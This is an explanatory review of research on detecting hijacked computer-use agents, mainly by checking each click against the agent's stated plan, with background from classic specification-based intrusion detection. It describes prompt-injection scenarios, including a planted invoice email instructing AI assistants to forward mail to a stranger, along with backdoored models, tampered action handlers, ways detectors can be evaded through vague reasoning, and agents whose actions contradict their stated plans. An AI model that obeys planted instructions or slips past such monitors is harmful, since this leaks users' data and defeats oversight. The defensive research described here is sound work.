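# Detecting hijacked computer-use agents by comparing what they intend with what they do

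## Computer-use agents and how they are hijacked

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by reading screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. A user types a request in ordinary language, such as finding a flight or tidying a folder, and the agent works through it in the same programs a person would use. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell models that can do this. The agent reads whatever is on the screen, including text and images put there by strangers, and some of that material can make it act for an attacker. The attacker doesn't need to break into the computer and can simply send an email or put up a web page, then wait for an agent to look at it.

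One idea for catching a hijack is to compare what the agent intends with what it does. Agents often state their next step before taking it, and the user's request is also on record, so a click that fits neither should look suspicious. Specification-based detection, an older method in computer security, similarly raises an alarm when a program departs from a description of its permitted behaviour. How well the idea carries over to agents depends a good deal on where the statement of intent comes from and who else could have influenced it.

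### One cycle of the agent

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide for its Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for a picture of a cat on the desktop. Partway through the task, after receiving a screenshot, the model returns a sentence stating that it will open the web browser, a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, and a request for a new screenshot. The developer's program performs the click, captures the screen and sends the image back. This loop repeats until the model returns a response with no actions. Each click, keystroke, scroll or text entry in the loop is a graphical user interface (GUI) action.

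The model itself never touches the computer. It produces structured text, and other software turns that text into mouse movements. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write the arrangement as a system of three parts, a model M, an action parser P and an environment T. Without an attacker, one step looks like this:

$$y_t = M(I_t, b, h_t), \qquad a_t = P(y_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = T(E_t, a_t)$$

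Here $I_t$ is the screenshot, $b$ is the user's task, $h_t$ is the history so far, and $E_t$ is the state of the computer. The model's output $y_t$ includes anything the agent writes about its next step, and $a_t$ is the parsed action, such as a click.

Agents in real products can produce more complex output than one sentence followed by one click. A single Claude response can contain several actions, which can complete a multistep operation before anyone checks it, so Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action. OpenAI also lets its models return an ordered list of actions, but for GPT-6 Astra it recommends having the model write a short program, possibly with loops and conditions, that controls the mouse and keyboard. A detector designed to compare one sentence with one click has trouble with such a program.

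### Who keeps the record, and how much reasoning it holds

The developer who runs a computer-use agent holds most of the record of its actions. Anthropic says that screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes from a Claude session stay in the developer's environment. It processes the images and action requests that pass through its service, and says it keeps them only under its general retention terms. OpenAI also receives the screenshots, and warns that turning off response storage does not end every form of retention. The vendor can therefore see which actions the model requested, but confirming which were carried out requires records from the developer's machine.

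The sample logging code that Anthropic gives developers records each action's type, parameters and result, but not the sentence the agent wrote before the action. A developer who copied this code and kept no other record would have no statement of intent to check afterwards.

The models also reason at length in text before they act, but none of the three vendors shares that text. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, the model's own step-by-step reasoning. By default, the current Claude models return an empty field and attach the full reasoning only in encrypted form, though a developer can request a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also hides raw reasoning and supplies a summary on request, while Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries that developers must switch on. Models with downloadable weights are the exception because whoever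 runs one can read everything it generates, as a user notes about OpenAI's gpt-oss in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*.

Some models also describe their actions in text meant for an onlooker. Several recent Claude models can write a progress update before an action, covering what the model has found and what it will do next. Anthropic cautions that the model may skip these updates, that it writes fewer of them in long chains of actions, and that the developer receives a summary of the update. OpenAI has "commentary" messages that can precede an action. Google's format is the most convenient for a detector. According to Google's *Computer use*, the actions of Gemini 3 models include an "intent" field next to the coordinates. For example, a click on a search box comes with a line explaining that the click is for typing the destination. Google's sample program prints the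 intent and then performs the click without comparing the two.

All of these texts can serve as the agent's stated plan, which is what the agent says in its written reasoning that it will do next. But on commercial models they are either summaries or remarks written for an audience, so the reasoning that led to the click may have been different.

### Instructions planted on the screen

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that they reach the model without coming from its user. *MIRAGE* (2026) traces the idea to 2023 work by Greshake and colleagues on applications built around language models. In agents that work from screenshots, the same model receives the user's request, the history and the screenshot. It generates the next action from all of these, including the untrusted parts of the screenshot, so it has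 to determine which text carries the user's authority.

Visual prompt injection places the attacker's instructions in the rendered image. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested it with 306 cases on five platforms. Attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against computer-use agents and up to 100% against browser-only agents, though the agents tested are now old. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) included 50 tasks with misleading pop-ups tailored to each task, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the trusting option in at least one of three runs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so on 94% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus on 44%. Newer models have replaced both, so the results are probably better evidence of how much models differ than of present risk.

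Vendors still consider the problem unsolved. Anthropic has trained its models to resist injections and scans screenshots with classifiers, but it warns that instructions on web pages or in images might still override the user's. Google offers a similar scan, but developers must enable it. OpenAI's rule for developers is that on-screen text can never grant permission.

An injection does not have to be readable. Liu and colleagues studied an attack in which the attacker controls one image region on a web page. The image contains no written instruction, only a pattern that pushes the model towards a harmful command. The pattern changed the model's output much more often than it produced a valid action, and only a minority of cases ended in a real change to files, settings or services. The researchers also built each pattern using the model they then attacked, which an outsider cannot do directly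 with a closed commercial model. In some successful attacks, the agent carried out the attacker's command and then went back to the user's task, so a detector cannot treat a finished task as evidence that the agent was not hijacked.

### Tampered models and tampered software

Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the system prompt, the user's instruction, the model's weights, the action parser, the software that controls the environment, or the logs. This list is also a reasonable guide to the other places where an agent can go wrong.

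A tampered model has a backdoor in its weights, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. An attacker can plant the backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attack doesn't need a suspicious instruction on the screen, because the trigger can look like anything.

An attacker can also hijack an agent by tampering with the software between the model and the screen. OpenAI calls this layer the action handler, the code that turns the model's requests into real mouse and keyboard actions. Google's Gemini gives positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which the developer's handler must scale to fit the screen. Someone who alters the handler can send the mouse to Delete when the model outputs a click on Save, and the model's output shows no sign of the attack. An ordinary bug can also misplace clicks. When clicks consistently land off to one side, Anthropic suggests checking for coordinates that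 were not rescaled.

Attackers have already tampered with the software around models. Ding and colleagues cite the supply-chain compromise of LiteLLM, a library that applications use to call language models, as a case of serious risk hidden inside workflows that seemed normal. Malicious code in the handler's position could also rewrite the action log, which could mislead any detector that trusts the log.

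### The March invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to "save the March invoice from my email to the Invoices folder." If the agent isn't hijacked, the run might go as follows.

1. The first screenshot shows the inbox. The agent writes that it will search for the invoice, clicks the search box and types "March invoice".
2. The next screenshot lists the results. The agent writes that it will open the supplier's message, and clicks on it.
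3. The message has a PDF attached. The agent writes that it will download the attachment, and clicks the download button.
4. A dialog opens. The agent selects the Invoices folder and clicks Save.
5. The last screenshot shows the file in its folder, and the agent reports that it has finished.

Now suppose a stranger has sent the user an email with "March invoice" in the subject line. Its body contains instructions for AI assistants to forward the user's recent mail to an outside address.

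1. The agent searches exactly as before. The results now include the stranger's message.
2. The agent opens the stranger's message. This is still reasonable, and a careful human assistant might well do the same.
3. The new screenshot contains the planted instructions. The agent selects some recent mail, clicks Forward, types the stranger's address and clicks Send.
4. It returns to the results, opens the supplier's message and saves the PDF to the Invoices folder.
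5. It reports that the invoice is in its folder, which is true.

At step 3, the agent might write that it has to forward some mail before downloading the invoice, and then do so. This is a plan-level hijack, which changes both what the agent says it will do and what it does. The agent might instead click Forward after writing that it will download the attachment. This is an action-level hijack, which changes the action but leaves the stated plan harmless.

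Some protections do not depend on what the agent says. Google has a safety category that restricts an agent from sending email on its own, which could stop step 3 under either kind of hijack. It would also delay a user who wanted an email sent.

An agent can also leak confidential information without being hijacked. Ding and colleagues describe tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to forward a document containing credentials to an outside recipient, without any instructions from an attacker. The click looks the same on the screen as it would if the agent had been hijacked.

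### What a click can be compared with

The click on Forward can be held against the user's request, against a reference plan, or against the agent's stated plan.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable test of whether an action fits the user's request. An action passes if it serves the user's instruction and not somebody else's, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably count as a contribution to the task. Clumsy or exploratory steps can also pass. An executed action that nobody can justify as serving the request, such as forwarding mail to a stranger, is a request-action mismatch. The attacker's email cannot alter the request, but the request is eleven words long and doesn't mention search boxes or dialogs. A judge therefore has to infer which steps serve it, and a judge that looks at the screen will also read the attacker's text.

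A reference plan is a list of expected actions that a component draws up from the user's request without having read any untrusted content. For the invoice, the plan might be to search the mail, open the message, download the attachment and save it to Invoices. The plan does not include forwarding, and the stranger's email could not have added it. However, because the planner has not seen the inbox, the plan will be wrong if the supplier sent a link instead of an attachment, even when there is no attack.

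The stated plan describes the click most closely, because the agent writes it for that step. A plan-action mismatch occurs when the executed action differs from this plan. But the agent writes the plan after looking at the screen, so anyone who can put content on the screen has some influence over it. In Google's format, the same response contains both the intent and the coordinates, so an injection that influences one has a good chance of influencing the other.

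| Source of intent | Can planted content change it? | Can a tampered model change it? | Can tampered software change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | No | No | Yes, if the request passes through that software |
| Reference plan | No | Only if that model writes the plan | Yes, if the plan passes through that software |
| Stated plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, before it reaches the detector |

### Measuring a detector

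Recall is the share of real hijacks that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent steps or sessions that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that are real hijacks. Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all steps or sessions that belong to a hijack.

Published figures do not always use these terms this way. Ning and colleagues count every flagged misaligned action as a correct catch, including mistakes the agent made without any attacker, so their precision measures how often an alarm means a misaligned action of any kind, not just a hijack. Of the 2,264 steps in their benchmark, 1,000 are misaligned, because they collected successful attack runs and added deliberate deviations to harmless ones. Misaligned steps are surely far less common in everyday use, and when hijacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce many more false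 alarms than real ones.

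## Intrusion detection by comparing a program with its specification

Intrusion detection is the branch of computer security that deals with noticing attacks on running systems. In the 1990s, researchers in the field worked on a problem much like that of the hijacked agent. For example, a mail server might run with administrator rights and read messages from anyone. An attacker could send it a message that exploits a bug and makes it open a command line for them. The program file on disk would be unchanged, so the attack could be detected only from what the program does as it runs.

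### Signatures, profiles and specifications

*Specification-based Anomaly Detection* (Sekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2002) sorts intrusion detectors by what they compare behaviour with. Misuse detection uses signatures, which are patterns from known attacks. It recognises those attacks accurately but has no signatures for new ones. Anomaly detection uses a profile of normal behaviour, which software learns during a period without attacks. Dorothy Denning set out the general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), with statistical profiles of how people normally use a system. Such a profile can reveal a new attack, but it can also cause a false alarm when an employee starts a new project. Specification-based detection uses a description of permitted behaviour, usually written by hand. Unfamiliar behaviour raises no alarm if the description permits it.

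For the agent saving the March invoice, a signature might be the phrase "ignore previous instructions" in an email. A profile might show that this agent has never forwarded mail. A specification would list the steps that saving an invoice can involve, which would not include forwarding mail.

*Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) gives the main argument for specifications. To write a signature, someone must first find the vulnerability, which is often subtle. Someone can write a specification from the program's function and the security policy without knowing how an attacker will get in. Ko's prototype caught several attacks instantly, but they were known attacks, so the test did not show how it would do against new ones. Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt published a fuller version of the method in 1997, which also covered attacks that exploit the timing between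 programs.

Uppuluri and Sekar (2001), in *Experiences with specification-based intrusion detection*, tested the idea more thoroughly, using evaluations that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in 1999. They reported that writing the specifications took modest effort and that their system detected known and unknown attacks with very few false positives. A year later, however, Sekar and colleagues wrote that detailed specifications take time to write, and that saving time with looser ones means missing more attacks.

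### Learning what is normal from short sequences

Most of this research involves monitoring system calls, because a program can do little damage without them. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, used recordings of normal runs in place of a written specification. They noted which calls followed which within a short sliding window. In one of their examples the window is four calls long and the normal recording is:

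`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

From this, the software learns that `read` can come directly after `open`, that `mmap` can come two places after it, and so on. Now suppose a new run has `open` where the second `mmap` was. Four pairs in the new run never occurred in the recording, including an `open` directly after another `open`. For a run of $L$ calls, where each call is compared with the next $k$, the number of pairs to check is

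$$k\left(L - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)$$

With $L = 8$ and $k = 3$ this comes to 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4 in 18, or 22%.

The researchers then built a database for sendmail, a widely used mail server, from 112 artificial messages that produced more than 1.5 million calls. About 1,500 entries covered all of these calls, and almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000. Other programs were easy to tell apart from sendmail because roughly 5% to 32% of their sequences were missing from its database at a window size of six.

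Attacks were harder to tell apart from harmless faults. With windows of 11 calls, successful intrusions into sendmail produced between 0.3% and 5.3% abnormal sequences. A harmless fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding mail to each other, produced 2.3%. Any threshold low enough to catch the weakest intrusion would have flagged that fault too. Forrest and colleagues didn't set a threshold, so their experiment gives no false-positive rate. Normal sendmail runs had no mismatches, but the researchers had already added every mismatch from normal mail to the database.

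They also listed what the method would miss. In a race-condition attack, the intruder grabs a file just before a privileged program restricts access to it, and the program's own calls look normal. The method also ignores the arguments of calls, such as which file a program opens. It analyzed recorded calls, at about 1,250 per second on the workstations of the time.

A follow-up by Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, added recordings from real users to the artificial ones. Other researchers criticised the approach for its false alarms and its weakness against mimicry attacks, which reach their goal through behaviour the detector accepts as normal.

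### An automaton for a small program

A program that saves an email attachment might open the message, read it piece by piece, open a new file, write the attachment into it, close the file and exit. These permitted calls form a finite automaton, a set of states with labelled moves between them.

| Current state | Permitted call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `open` | Reading |
| Reading | `read` | Reading |
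| Reading | `open` | Writing |
| Writing | `write` | Writing |
| Writing | `close` | Closing |
| Closing | `exit` | Done |

A normal run might be `open, read, read, open, write, close, exit`. The detector accepts this run because each call matches a move from the current state and the run ends in Done.

Now suppose the attachment's name is so long that it spills past the memory the program set aside for it and replaces some of the program's instructions with the attacker's. The run begins `open, read, read` as before. The fourth call is `execve`, which starts another program, in this case a command line for the attacker. The automaton is in the Reading state, where it permits only `read` and `open`, so the detector rejects the run. If the detector sits between the program and the operating system, it can also block the call. *Synthesizing Fast Intrusion Prevention/Detection Systems from High-Level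 Specifications* presents a system designed to block intrusions this way, since most earlier work had detected them only after they had happened.

A second attacker gives the attachment a name that includes a folder path, so the program saves it over the file that controls who may log in. The calls are `open, read, read, open, write, close, exit`, as in the normal run, so the automaton accepts them. In a similar real attack on sendmail, the attacker mailed a file to a special address, and a decoding program saved it under whatever name and location the message specified. This was the intrusion that produced only 0.3% abnormal sequences.

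A specification can close this gap by including arguments. Sekar and Uppuluri's patterns can include conditions on values as well as the order of calls, so a rule could require the second `open` to name a file in the downloads folder. But someone has to think of that rule and know where users want their attachments saved.

### Why a complete model raises no false alarms

Software can also derive the automaton from the program itself. In 2001, Wagner and Dean showed how to do this from source code, and Giffin's *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection* does it from the compiled program. Both use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find every path execution could take.

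Let $P$ be the set of all call sequences the program's code can produce, and $M$ the set the model accepts. Static analysis aims for

$$P \subseteq M$$

A program running its own code correctly can only produce sequences in $P$, which are also in $M$, so the detector accepts them. A sequence outside $M$ must have come from something other than the program's code, so the detector raises no false alarms. A model learned from recordings can raise false alarms, because a legitimate run can take a path that never came up during training.

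The guarantee has two drawbacks. The model accepts any attack that stays within $P$, such as the attachment with the folder path, because the code can do that. $M$ is also usually larger than $P$, and an attacker can use whatever is in $M$ but outside $P$.

For example, suppose a program calls a short logging routine once before checking a password and once afterwards. A simple automaton with a single copy of the routine contains a path that enters it from the first call and returns to the point after the second, skipping the password check. The program can't take that path when running normally, because a routine always returns to the place that called it, but the automaton will accept the calls of an attacker who has taken over the program and follows that path.

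A pushdown automaton avoids this by keeping a stack of the places to return to. But Giffin says that the most precise models of this kind require too much computation to be practical, and that designers have historically given up precision for speed.

Statistics can reveal some attacks that a permissive specification allows. Sekar and colleagues wrote a state machine for a gateway, the machine that passes traffic between the internet and an office network. After a packet arrives for an office computer, the gateway either passes it on or gives up when a timer runs out. Both outcomes are legitimate. But an attacker scanning for computers will send packets to many addresses that don't exist, so the number of timeouts will jump. The system could detect the scan from this jump, even though it had no rule about scanning.

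On test data from Lincoln Laboratory, this combination detected every probing and denial-of-service attack within its scope, with an average of 5.5 false alarms a day. It processed a day's traffic, about 0.7 gigabytes, in under ten minutes. The researchers acknowledged that others had questioned how realistic the data was. They kept their specifications looser than the official network standards, partly because stricter ones could reject valid traffic over small differences in interpretation.

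### From system calls to GUI actions

One can apply the same method to a computer-use agent by treating each GUI action as a system call, the task as the program, and a statement of intent as the specification. In the invoice task, the detector would accept the search and raise an alarm at the click on Forward, as it did at `execve`.

The first difficulty is that the name of a GUI action gives very little information about what the action does. Forrest and colleagues put the number of Unix system calls at about 180, and `execve` is suspicious in many programs whatever its arguments. An agent has perhaps a dozen kinds of action, and almost every task mixes clicks and typing. The click on Forward and the click on Download differ only in their coordinates, so a detector that ignored arguments would treat them as the same action. A detector that uses the coordinates must infer from the screenshot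 what was under the pointer, and a stranger may have supplied part of that screenshot.

A deeper problem is that an agent has no code that spells out the task. Giffin notes that binary analysis is unsuitable for programs in interpreted languages. The compiled program in that case is the interpreter, and analysing it reveals little about any particular script it runs. A computer-use agent presents much the same problem. Its surrounding software and model weights are fixed, but neither determines which buttons the agent will click for a given request. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) similarly point out in *Agent-Sentry* that nobody knows beforehand everything any agent can do or the order in which it will do it.

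This undermines the guarantee that every alarm is real. For an agent with a mouse and keyboard, $P$ includes nearly anything a person could do at the same computer, such as forwarding mail to strangers. A model that contained all of $P$ would raise no false alarms, but it would raise hardly any real ones either. A useful specification for an agent has to forbid some things the agent can do, and it will sometimes forbid legitimate actions by mistake.

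The request doesn't specify which actions are acceptable. The request about the March invoice leaves open whether to search for the message or scroll to it, and whether to create the folder if it doesn't exist. There may be dozens of acceptable ways to carry it out. A different request can also make a forbidden action legitimate. If the user had asked the agent to send the invoice to an accountant, clicking Forward would be correct. Sendmail did the same job for every message, which is probably why the number of distinct patterns levelled off so quickly. An agent that gets a new request every time has much less reason to repeat the same patterns.

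Finally, a hijacked agent still runs its own code. In the overflow attack, the attacker's instructions replace the program's own and produce the strange call. A prompt injection changes neither the software nor the model. The model reads text and chooses an action, as it does in every run without an attack.

### Rules that stay the same from task to task

Some researchers have built fixed specifications for agents, which cover things an agent should avoid or ask about, whatever the user has requested. Others write a new specification for each task before the agent reads any untrusted content.

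*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such rules by hand. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule triggers before any transfer, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a different action, or tell the model to reconsider.

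The main test used an agent that writes and runs code. The researchers gave it risky instructions in 25 categories, and it tried to run 422 programs, of which the rules flagged 333. In two of the categories, the programs did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged about 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run as harmless, so around one alarm in six was unnecessary. That share is quite high, given that the people who wrote the rules had descriptions of the same risks to work from.

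The language also worked on an agent controlling a robot arm. The rules stopped every hazardous task, but the agent's success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking a rule took less than three milliseconds on average, while a typical run took 10 to 25 seconds. Asking the user or a model takes longer than checking a rule.

Writing rules takes work, so Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had OpenAI's o1, now a very old model, write them. For the robot, o1's rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% in detecting unsafe actions, rather than hijacks. Some of the errors were of a kind common in specifications. One rule banned all pouring to prevent spills, which also stopped the robot from watering plants. Another let the robot heat a kettle full of wine.

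None of these tests involved an attacker. The user gave the dangerous instructions directly, and the rules applied to the resulting action regardless of who had asked for it. A rule requiring confirmation before sending email would therefore have the same drawback as Google's restriction on sending.

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) does take account of who asked. The system turns a record of an agent's run into a graph of the kind engineers use to analyse programs. The nodes include the user's request, the agent's written thoughts, each tool it calls, the tool's parameters and the results. The edges show which pieces of information influenced which later steps. The system then labels the data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and checks the labels against security rules before each tool runs. In the invoice example, the graph would connect the address in the "To" field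 to the stranger's email, and a rule against letting untrusted text decide where private mail goes would block the message.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that use software tools, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate to 3% and lowered task completion by about 1%. It did better than every other defence tested except one that retrained the model. AgentArmor does not cover tampered models or tools that return falsified results.

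AgentArmor's weak point is probably the edges of its graph. In ordinary code, an analyst can trace exactly which variable feeds which function, but a language model mixes everything it has read, so AgentArmor has to infer which earlier text led to a given action. Sequeira and Iqbal object that AgentArmor builds the graph with another language model, which also reads the untrusted content. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe their system as insensitive to adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence. That would be surprising if the attacker can influence the model that builds the graph.

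Sequeira and Iqbal's system, Agent-Sentry, learns what an agent may do from earlier legitimate runs, so it is closer to Forrest's method than to one based on a written specification. It records the order of tool calls and where each argument came from, such as the user's request, the contact list or a stranger's email. For an email agent, forwarding a message and then deleting it would be unusual, and might mean an attacker is removing the traces.

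Each proposed action passes through up to three checks. A classifier compares the action with past runs and allows it, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For ambiguous actions, the system checks the argument values against a list of known values and allows the action if they are on the list and came from trusted sources. A language model judges the remaining actions by comparing them with the user's request.

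On AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of innocent runs. Blocking about one innocent run in twenty is a serious problem if hijacks are rare, as Stefan Axelsson argued about intrusion detection generally. On the researchers' own larger benchmark, Agent-Sentry blocked over 96% of attacks and preserved up to 96.4% of the agent's usefulness. That benchmark includes requests that explicitly state sensitive details, such as a recipient, which presumably makes it easier to check where an argument came from. The agent itself reports the source of each argument, and a hijacked agent might report it wrongly. Sequeira and Iqbal say they do not fully trust these reports on their own.

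AgentArmor and Agent-Sentry both monitor tool calls with names and parameters, such as a call to send an email to a particular address. Before either system could check a computer-use agent's click, another component would have to recognise the Send button and read the recipient's address from the screen. Agent-Sentry also depends on the agent having a narrow job, such as handling email. It does not cover general-purpose assistants, whose past runs are less useful for predicting what the next user will ask for.

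## Checking each click against the agent's own stated reasoning

Nobody can write a specification by hand for every new request, but the agent's stated plan can serve as the specification for each click. A detector could raise an alarm whenever a click differs from what the plan says.

Most of the research on this comparison comes from people who build phone agents and isn't about security. They found that the agents often work out the right step and then take a different one. This matters for catching hijacks because an agent that contradicts itself without any attacker would set off a false alarm.

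### From a sentence to a verdict

In the March invoice task, suppose the supplier's message is open on a screen 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. There is a Download button at (1500, 900) and a Forward button 200 pixels to its left. The agent writes "The invoice is attached as a PDF. I'll click the download button" and then outputs a click at (1306, 894). A detector could compare the two like this:

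1. Find the next action in the text. The opening sentence only describes the screen, so the plan is to click the download button.
2. Find the place that the plan refers to. The control that fits "the download button" is the one at (1500, 900).
3. Find what the click would hit. The point (1306, 894) lies inside the Forward button.
4. Compare the type of action, the target and any typed text. Both actions are clicks and neither involves typing, but the targets differ, so this is a plan-action mismatch.

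Finding the next action is harder when the agent writes about several. In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) scored their agents with a simple rule that looks for the last expression in the reasoning that resembles a program command or, if there isn't one, the last word that names an action. If the agent writes that it will click the download button and then type a folder name, the rule takes typing as the plan and reports a mismatch when the agent correctly clicks Download. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the rule can also mistake a mention of an app's "Home" tab for a plan to press the phone's home button.

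The rule for choosing training examples is much stricter. It requires one immediate action in the last four sentences of the agent's reasoning and rejects negations, multiple steps and conflicting actions. Text to be typed must be in quotation marks, and a plan to click must include exact coordinates. "I'll click the download button" would fail because it gives no coordinates, even though a person would understand it.

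Checking a click against a plan written in ordinary words requires a checker that can see the screen. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model that reads the agent's reasoning, the history and the screenshot, then outputs the action the reasoning implies. The model gets the screenshot because a phrase like "the confirm button below" is ambiguous without it.

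A second model that predicts the action from the agent's reasoning will output one however vague the reasoning is. If the agent writes only "I'll deal with this message", the second model might choose Download because that is the sensible thing to do with an invoice. The detector would then mostly be comparing the click with the second model's choice rather than with the agent's stated reasoning. A more cautious detector would treat the step as impossible to judge, but then a hijacked agent could get past it by writing vaguely.

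Working out what a click hits requires a map of the controls on the screen, which can come from an image model or from the descriptions that programs provide for screen readers. The map also has to be current. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) asked an agent to click a moving balloon. The agent chose the right point for the screenshot it had, but the balloon moved while the model was reasoning, and the click missed by 84 pixels.

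The same thing can happen in an inbox, where a new message pushes the others down and a click lands on the wrong one. A detector that used the old screenshot would report a match and miss the error. With a new screenshot, it would report a mismatch even though the agent had tried to do what it wrote. Chen and Wang fix the problem by moving the click to the target's latest position just before sending it, which raised success on the balloon task from 0% to 100%. A detector would have to check the corrected click, because the model's original coordinates no longer determine where the click lands.

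If the detector compares coordinates, it also needs a tolerance. The scoring rule that Cai and colleagues used accepts a distance of up to 14% of the screen's diagonal. That is 308 pixels on the example screen, so a click on Forward would pass as a click on Download. Their rule for choosing training examples allows one unit on a 0-to-999 grid, which is less than two pixels, so a click near the edge of the Download button would fail if the plan gave the button's centre. Checking which button contains the click avoids both errors, as long as the map is right.

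With a correct map, the verdicts for the invoice might be as follows.

| The agent writes that it will | It then | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| click the download button | clicks Download | Match |
| click the download button | clicks Forward | Mismatch |
| deal with this message | clicks Forward | Impossible to judge |
| download the PDF and save it to Invoices | clicks Download | Match, or a false alarm if the detector takes saving as the next action |
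| click the download button | presses a keyboard shortcut for downloading | Mismatch in type, although the result is the same |

### Separating bad plans from bad clicks

Dong and colleagues tested phone agents on recorded tasks in which every step has a reference action, the one that counts as correct. At step $n$, the agent produces some reasoning $c_n$ and an action $a_n$. The second model then works out the implied action $f(c_n)$ from the reasoning, the history $H_n$ and the screenshot $o_n$:

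$$f(c_n) = \arg\max_a P(a \mid c_n, H_n, o_n)$$

This is the action the second model considers most likely after reading all three. Writing $a_n^*$ for the reference action, each step gets two scores:

$$\mathrm{EM}_n = \mathbf{1}[a_n = a_n^*], \qquad \mathrm{GTA}_n = \mathbf{1}[f(c_n) = a_n^*]$$

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the agent took the correct action. Ground-truth alignment (GTA) is 1 if its reasoning pointed to the correct action. Two kinds of disagreement follow from these scores. The execution gap (EG) is the share of steps with correct reasoning and a wrong action, and the reasoning gap (RG) is the share with wrong reasoning and a correct action:

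$$\mathrm{EG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{GTA}_n = 1 \wedge \mathrm{EM}_n = 0]$$

$$\mathrm{RG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{GTA}_n = 0 \wedge \mathrm{EM}_n = 1]$$

A step in the reasoning gap can be harmless. In one example, a user wanted to hear news podcasts in the New York Times app. The agent wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, but it pressed the phone's own back button, which was the reference action. A detector that compared the stated and actual action types would have flagged this correct step.

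A deployed detector has no reference action. It can only check whether $f(c_n)$ differs from $a_n$, so the relevant measure is $D$, the total share of mismatched steps. Every step in either gap counts toward $D$, because only one of the two actions matches the reference. Steps where both actions are correct never count toward it.

Steps where both are wrong can go either way. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that misread a switch as off when it was on, planned to click it and did so. It was wrong twice but did not contradict itself. An agent that planned to open last year's invoice and then clicked Delete would be wrong twice and would also contradict itself. If $W$ is the share of steps where both are wrong, then

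$$\mathrm{EG} + \mathrm{RG} \;\le\; D \;\le\; \mathrm{EG} + \mathrm{RG} + W, \qquad W = 1 - \mathrm{EM} - \mathrm{EG}$$

where EM now stands for the average over all steps. GUI-Owl-7B, a model with downloadable weights, had an exact match of 65.22%, an execution gap of 12.31% and a reasoning gap of 4.74% on AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks. This gives $W = 22.47\%$, so the mismatch rate is somewhere between 17.05% and 39.52%. That is a wide range, because the agent was wrong in both respects on more than a fifth of steps.

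The lower bound assumes that $f(c_n)$ is correct and that "equal" means identical. If actions within some tolerance of the reference action also count as equal, a planned click can fall just inside the tolerance and the actual click a few pixels away, just outside it. The formula would count this as an execution gap, although the agent did nearly what it planned.

### How often agents contradict themselves without an attacker

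Dong and colleagues compared six models on three datasets. In 14 of the 18 combinations, the reasoning pointed to the correct action more often than the agent took it. The two gaps together ranged from 10.4% to 24.6% of steps. AgentCPM-GUI-8B had the smallest total and GUI-Owl-7B the largest, both on a dataset of Chinese apps. AgentCPM-GUI had been trained on Chinese apps, which probably helped.

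Some of this disagreement comes from the second model's mistakes. To check that model, pairs of people read a sample of 1,800 steps and decided whether the reasoning implied the reference action. The researchers dropped a step if the two people disagreed or if either found it undecidable, which left 1,431. Some undecidable steps had faulty reference actions, and others had reasoning too incomplete to interpret.

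On the remaining steps, the second model agreed with the people between 77% and 94% of the time, depending on the agent and dataset. For GUI-Owl-7B on the Chinese apps, which had the 24.6% gap, the second model was wrong on 21% of the sampled steps, which could account for much of the gap. The second model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, was also one of the agents in the test.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models contradict themselves less. Dong and colleagues tested versions of UI-TARS, another open model, with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. They report that the execution gap on AndroidControl fell steadily with size but stayed above 10% even at 72 billion. However, their detailed results show a gap of about 9.2% for the 7-billion versions on the same dataset, which is inconsistent with that trend. For GUI-Owl, going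 from 7 to 32 billion parameters narrowed the combined gaps on two datasets and widened them on the third.

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured mismatch more directly in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*. They gave GUI-Owl-7B's reasoning at each step to three larger models and had each model choose an action 32 times. They took each model's most frequent choice and counted the step as mismatched if the consensus of the three differed from the agent's action. They found mismatches in 2,493 of 10,000 steps.

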